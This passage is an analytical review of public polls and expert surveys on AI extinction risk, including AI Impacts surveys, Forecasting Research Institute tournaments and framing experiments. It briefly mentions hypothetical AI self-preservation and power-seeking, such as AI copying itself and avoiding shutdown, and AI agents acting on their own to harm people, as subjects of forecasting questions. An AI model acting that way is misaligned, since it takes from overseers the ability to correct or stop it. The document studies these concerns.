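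Pew's question measures general unease about AI, which rose steeply in 2023 and stayed high. Concern about the end of the human race, tracked in a separate series, was high that spring, declined gradually for a year and a half and then rose again. People seem to have settled into disliking the spread of AI while thinking only occasionally about the possibility that it could end humanity.

American opinion is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. In October 2025, Pew published answers to its question from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were the reverse. The United States, at 50%, was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, while only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned. South Koreans are familiar with technology, so knowing about AI doesn't automatically make a public wary. The survey doesn't measure how many people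 in these countries expect AI to end humanity, and nobody has tracked that belief across many countries from 2017 to 2025.

### How wording changes the answers

In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked Americans about several possible futures. Of those polled, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must have called both likely.

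A person could consistently hold both views. Stupid machines in charge of nuclear weapons might kill everyone, for example, but few respondents probably had that in mind. Pollsters have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially on subjects they have thought little about. A YouGov (2026) poll from the spring of 2026 supports this explanation. It put the question the other way round, asking how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and the majority reversed, with 54% of Americans saying that it was likely or had already happened and only 27% saying it was unlikely.

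Naming a danger also makes people more concerned about it. In the second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending for any reason, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race is concerned about it ending. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a specific story more convincing than the general claim that contains it. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and within weeks 45% were concerned that AI would. The cause may be similar, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

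The answers depend most of all on how strong the claim is and how people are allowed to reply:

| Poll | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | Think it likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
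| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023 | Think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov | August 2025 | Name AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023 | Think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years | 9% |

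The polls were taken at different dates, but opinion would have had to swing back and forth by dozens of points to produce this spread. A headline could cite a serious poll to report that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI, or that fewer than one in ten expect it soon. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had used another format. They asked 2,000 Americans how machines that could do most jobs better than people would turn out, and offered a range of outcomes. About 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and 5% chose "extremely good". Far fewer people choose extinction when they can also choose a less severe bad outcome.

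Some changes in wording have little effect. In April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments in the question, 61% with a quotation of the letter's warning, and 60% with quotations from both the letter and its critics. However, with about 330 people in each group, the test could only have detected differences of eight points or more.

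### Worry, belief and priority

People who say they are very concerned about AI ending the human race may mean that they think it will happen, or only that it would be dreadful. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers welcome the prospect. For AI the two figures happened to be close, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned. But 25% also thought it at least somewhat likely that aliens would wipe out humanity, so an answer of "somewhat likely" is weak evidence that a respondent expects the event.

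Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, tried to be more precise in the same spring by asking more than 2,400 American adults how likely extinction from AI was within a given period. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. In the same survey, 72% said they worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Most people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI ending the human race therefore seem to worry little about it day to day.

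People also ranked AI below several other dangers. In the poll of April 2023 it came fifth out of nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. Robots and AI came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis. Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned that AI would end the human race. Some people may have been worried about AI but left it out because they could name only three causes. Even so, most didn't place it near the top of the list.

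The clearest evidence of how voters rank AI against other issues comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The survey found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

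By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably cause human extinction and put it among their top issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether someone treated AI as a leading political issue.

Jain's title is overstated, because a voter who names the cost of living and health care isn't indifferent to everything else. Some may see extinction as remote, and others may think no politician can do anything about it. Many may also not believe it in the way they believe their rent is due. Someone who really expected everyone to die ought to rank other problems at least a little differently. Judging by the figures, many respondents seem to have used "likely" to express a mood about AI more than to make a forecast.

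Voters had a further reason to give other answers, because the survey took place in late May and early June 2026, before the summer's incidents made AI a central issue in American politics.

### What the public expects from AI's benefits

Pollsters have asked far less about existential promise. One early exception is "Scary Robots", a nationally representative British survey from 2018 by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal. They described four common hopes and four common fears about AI, and asked people how excited and how concerned each made them. The hopes included much longer lives and freedom from work, and the fears included machines making people obsolete or rising up against them.

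Only two of the eight stories excited people more than they worried them: AI making life easier and AI extending life, which is close to what Dario Amodei would promise six years later. So even in 2018, the British public had some appetite for AI's grander promises. But many respondents had only a vague idea of what AI was. When asked to explain it, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed, which may help explain why people can fear something without making it a political priority.

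Enthusiasm in the United States has since declined. At the end of 2024, 24% of Americans told YouGov that they were excited about advances in AI, but only 16% did in the spring of 2026. In 2026, Americans were still more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (46%) than for their own lives (28%). They see the most benefit in health care, where 43% thought in August 2025 that AI had already had a positive effect and 23% thought it had had a negative one.

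Few people seem to believe that AI will become extremely capable, which is the premise of both the large promises and the large warnings. In the 2026 survey, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. Only 28% thought it would be better than people at scientific research, while 33% thought it would be worse. For diagnosing illness, the figures were 31% and 34%. Yet 45% of the same sample were concerned that AI would end the human race. Much of the public became afraid without first raising their estimates of what machines would be able to do, as Hinton and Bengio had. This suggests that the public's worry has other sources, such as films, distrust of technology companies or a sense that things are moving too fast.

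### The polls of September 2026

A burst of polling followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

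The article rounds 63% up to "about two-thirds". A better measure of serious alarm is the 37% who chose one of the two strongest answers. The 17% who called the end of humanity almost certain are more pessimistic than nearly any researcher who has published a p(doom).

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the highest figure of all, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Could potentially threaten" is about the weakest wording a pollster could use, and a well-informed sceptic might agree with it. Only 2% gave no answer, whereas 18% told YouGov in the spring that they weren't sure. Even among YouGov's respondents with an opinion, only 54% were concerned, so the rise to 73% may reflect the events of the summer as well as the softer wording.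 Separating the two effects would require an earlier poll that asked Quinnipiac's question.

Quinnipiac had asked one of its other questions in March, and the results had changed little by September, when 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. People's fears for humanity may have changed over the summer, but what they expected from AI in their own lives hardly did.

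Most people also don't have the classic loss-of-control story in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These results are compatible, since someone can fear both and fear human misuse more. But harm to people can be much less severe than extinction, so the CBS question isn't evidence of what people think about extinction.

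The three pollsters also asked what should happen next, and the answers again depended heavily on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to carry on because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS likewise found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners who cite Politico's 48% as support for a halt are probably counting many people who would accept a slowdown.

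About half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings that the technology could kill humanity, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the same leaders. These findings are compatible, since people can believe that executives mean what they say about the danger and trust them less because they keep building the technology.

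British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction that month, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same warnings.

### Liberals and conservatives

For most of the period, fear of extinction from AI was not partisan in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction. That gap probably had more to do with climate change, which 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans chose, leaving Democrats with fewer choices for other causes. News coverage of the danger had no strong political leaning either.

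By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 44% of conservatives. Conservatives had previously been the more concerned group, by three points. If each group contained about 300 people, the margin of error for the difference would be around ten points, so the new 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The partisan divide may be recent. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, a difference well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. Because many Democrats call themselves moderates, these figures may understate a divide that already existed among committed liberals.

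Other polls from that September also found more concern on the Democratic side, but the size of the gap varied. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap in a poll for The Economist, where 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The wider gap isn't surprising, because that question covers every kind of risk, including lost jobs, and these figures count only the most worried answer.

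The most likely reason for the split is that AI became associated with Trump. His administration had made AI dominance a national goal, and he had publicly played down the warnings. Voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already like or dislike. If so, the association changed views almost entirely among liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points. Concern among conservatives barely changed, falling by one point.

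Conservatives were about as concerned about AI in 2026 as they had been in 2023, even though President Trump had dismissed the danger. In a Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters said they would rather pause AI than press on.

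## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

The best evidence of what AI researchers think as a field, beyond those who signed open letters, comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that highly advanced AI would have an outcome as bad as human extinction. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

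### Who answered and what they said

In 2016 AI Impacts invited everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, to take a survey. In 2022 it invited a random half of those who had published at the same two conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes.

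| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
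| Share who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share who gave it at least 50% | 3% | 9% | – |

For the question about tasks, respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the question about outcomes, they were told to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and they divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The example of the best result was rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example of the worst was human extinction.

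In 2022 AI Impacts added more direct questions, because "extremely bad" might cover milder disasters. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random:

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
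| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

The first version of the question covers every way AI could bring this about, including loss of control, so its answers should be at least as high as those to the second, but they were lower. Researchers, like YouGov's respondents, are apparently prone to the conjunction fallacy.

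Their answers in 2023 were inconsistent in another way. When asked directly, they put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 16% on average, but they gave only 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, which ought to include it. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide the total between it and milder ones.

### Why the dates moved

The 2023 survey took place in October, 14 months after the previous one, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. The addition of new conferences doesn't explain the shift, because researchers who published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

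The dates depend heavily on the method. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the event was by a given year. The first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years and the second within 34 years, so the headline year of 2047 combines two different answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning each person's answers into a curve, and then combining the curves, requires further judgement. But even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years made in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates looks real.

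More oddly, the respondents expected machines to master every occupation 69 years after they mastered every task, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the goal seem harder.

Definitions also explain why an earlier survey gave earlier dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. They defined this as machines that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than doing everything better and more cheaply.

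Some of the 2023 forecasts already look much too slow. The researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's AI only three years later, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the AI until near the end. The proof may not strictly meet the survey's condition that the machine get no further human input, but that would hardly explain an error of a couple of decades.

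### Why the median stayed at 5%

Respondents could answer every question about danger without saying when advanced AI would arrive. For one question, they were told to assume that it would exist at some point, and most of the others had no deadline. Even the version limited to 100 years covers both 2047 and 2060. A researcher could therefore bring the expected arrival date forward by 13 years without changing the probability they gave for danger.

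Yoshua Bengio became more worried because an earlier arrival of advanced AI would leave less time to learn how to control it. The typical survey respondent either did not make that connection or thought it made little difference.

The median also hides a lot of disagreement. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that the median answer in 2022 was 5%, but 48% of researchers said at least 10%, and 9% said at least 50%. In 2016, only 3% said at least 50%. The share of very worried researchers had tripled without affecting the median, which depends only on the middle of the distribution.

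Respondents' preference for round numbers also helps keep the median stable. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more, so about a fifth answered at least 5% but less than 10%. The median would have reached 10% only if another 12% of all respondents had raised their answers to that level, so opinion could shift quite a bit without changing the median.

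The mean is more sensitive, and it fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, too large a drop to be chance with samples of 559 and 2,704. But the mean answer to the direct question about extinction rose by half a point. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the comparison could have missed a change of a few points either way. It is at least clear that researchers as a group did not become much more worried in the year when Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio went public with their concerns.

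Most respondents were also hopeful. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean probability of 23% for "extremely good" outcomes, well over twice the figure for extremely bad ones. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Many ordinary researchers thus combined hope and fear, as Dario Amodei did in his essays. But the survey's wording for an extremely good outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is vaguer than an end to disease or scarcity, so the answers are only rough evidence of belief in existential promise.

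### Criticisms of the surveys

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had a response rate of 15%, so its results could be badly skewed if the people who didn't answer held different views. A reader commenting on the paper argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. A fairly small difference between the two groups would change the headline median. If 48% of the people who didn't reply would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of respondents, the median for everyone contacted would have been below 5%.

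AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying people, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that the survey would attract more junior people, and she seems to have been right. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had also left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

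These differences probably didn't affect the result much, because the groups held similar views. Respondents in academia and in industry, for example, both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. But if a person's job and sex barely predict their opinion, matching the sample on those traits is little evidence that it is balanced in opinion.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, contains a better test. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that figure. By contrast, a self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the extinction question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

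The test doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that people who find the subject silly didn't respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had avoided the survey because of their opinions. Even if all of them would have said less than 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, the median would still be 5%. It would drop below 5% if the share were about 16%, so the 5% figure is plausible but uncertain.

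Whatever the non-respondents believed, about 1,000 people who had published at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. By 2023, then, AI researchers were among those with such worries. Oren Etzioni had said in 2018 that the supporters of such worries were philosophers, social scientists and writers, but the 2016 survey suggests that this was wrong even then.

Critics also pointed to the survey's sponsors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, paid for the 2023 round, and the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that some in the field are uncomfortable with that movement setting the agenda. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Although a sponsor can influence which questions a survey asks, it would have trouble influencing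 thousands of anonymous answers, which AI Impacts has published.

The objections to the wording are stronger. Dietterich complained that some questions required respondents to assume machines that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to people permanently losing power, though it mentions some evidence that the share for extinction is low. Headlines in January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore wrong about what many respondents had in mind.

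Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". An experiment in another study gives reason to share his doubt. Members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The 2023 paper is inconsistent on this second point. In one table, 71% of those researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but in another, the same group's median is 5%.

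Her first reply is convincing up to a point, since the respondents probably did mean a probability well above one in a million. But their answers depend so much on how the question is asked that they are rough impressions, and a typical researcher who writes 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether careful discussion would bring people's estimates of existential risk closer together. It recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. Both groups wrote down the reasons for their estimates,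 argued in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most about AI. The median specialist gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

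Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassment, as with a forecast for 2100. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

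The conditions for debate were poor, however. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting nearly everything in the meantime. The participant described their teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A commenter on the announcement calculated that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, so their disagreement with the superforecasters may partly have been one between people inside and outside that movement.

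By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the organisers could compare the accuracy of superforecasters and specialists. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

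This doesn't make the specialists right about extinction. The climate specialists had also expected faster progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought AI was.

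### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a much smaller group. It chose 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Because it picked them for their disagreement, their forecasts don't represent any wider group. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried participants 31.

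A worried group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a permanent collapse of population or the economy. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the other side's arguments. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

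The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* sets out four possible reasons for the gap between the two sides. Misunderstanding was an unlikely cause, because each side could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. The participants looked for a question that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

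The other two reasons explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried gave 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how fast the world changes.

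The last reason was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Neither starting point is specific to AI, which may be why 80 hours of discussion about AI changed them so little.

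The sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw AI display dangerous abilities or seek power in the real world. Some of the incidents of 2026 are closer to that than anything available in 2023. The sceptics also took the stakes seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The expert panel that began in 2025

In its next project, the institute surveys the same people over time. Since June 2025, it has asked new questions about once a month of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding report, covers the first three rounds.

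Experts disagreed widely from the start. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

In the spring of 2026 the panel repeated one of its first questions, how important AI is likely to be in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on the level of electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Superforecasters' answers shifted more, and the public's barely changed.

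The same experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. That is later than the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, even though the panel's definition of AGI left out physical work. The two dates can't show whether AI researchers became more cautious after 2023, because the panel includes many people who don't build AI and had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed. The experts' forecasts may still underestimate the pace of progress. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours four times out of five, but a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

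The next round, in May and June, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improved by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts connect faster AI progress with danger when a question mentions speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. This makes it more likely that the estimate in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5% partly because the questions didn't mention timing.

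A different panel produced much more alarming figures. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a study with three rounds of questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or very large-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Online fraud might therefore qualify if losses were high enough. The two panels' answers differ so much mainly because they were estimating different things.

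### Where experts are more hopeful than the public

The Pew Research Center published the best-known comparison of expert and public opinion on AI in April 2025, using polls from the previous year. It surveyed about 1,000 American experts, who had written or presented work at AI conferences, and more than 5,000 other adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

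The institute's panel found a smaller gap in 2026, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting a positive effect over the same number of years. The two surveys' figures for experts are almost identical. Their figures for the public differ because the panel's non-experts are mostly keen participants in earlier research, and probably also because the questions differed. Pew's 17% is the better guide to what ordinary Americans think.

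Experts share some of the public's concerns about AI. In the 2026 panel, 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's polls, more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event, such as an accident or attack, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. Among these experts, as among the researchers surveyed in 2023, expecting powerful AI seems to increase both hope and fear.

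### What changed among experts

Support for safety research grew more clearly than the typical estimate of danger. In 2016, 49% of those surveyed by AI Impacts wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. The share rose to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. About a third wanted "much more" in both later surveys, more than double the 2016 share, according to AI Impacts. Nearly all of this growth came before ChatGPT's release, so neither the chatbot nor the warnings of 2023 can have caused it. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, including work on making AI's decisions understandable, so someone who thought extinction absurd could still have wanted more of it.

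Researchers were much less united on whether AI progress should slow down. Seven months after the pause letter, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. More than half thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can hold that view and still put the chance of disaster at 5%, for instance if they think the public fears the wrong things.

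The anonymous survey answers also help explain the public warnings. In 2016 the median researcher already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, yet a year later the researchers whom reporters called mostly mocked Elon Musk for raising the subject. By 2023 many prominent researchers were publicly warning of the danger, but the typical anonymous estimate was still 5%. Some researchers had changed their minds, and the minority who were very worried had grown by 2022, but many others had probably changed only what they were prepared to say in public.

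That conclusion holds only up to October 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had apparently not published the results by December 2026.

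## Experiments on framing and persuasion

Survey experiments test whether a warning about AI changes people's minds by assigning people to messages at random. In large enough groups, age, politics and earlier fears will be similar on average, so if the groups then answer differently, the message is probably the reason. A control group, which reads nothing or something neutral, shows what people would have said anyway. A poll can't isolate the effect of a warning, because people who have read it may differ in other ways from people who haven't. Someone who already fears AI, for example, is more likely to click on an article about extinction.

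### The distraction claim

The largest of these experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called such talk fearmongering and contrasted it with serious discussion of "actual risks", in a passage reproduced in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk. The same month, Meredith Whittaker called the warnings a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, said putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according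 to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

These critics made two different claims. The first was that individuals might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. The second was that institutions, which have limited time and money, might spend less of both on such problems if they focused on extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, and finds several of its steps weak. For example, critics blame such talk for the hype and investment around AI, but the paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. The paper grants, though, that technology executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms.

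### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether existential risk narratives distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

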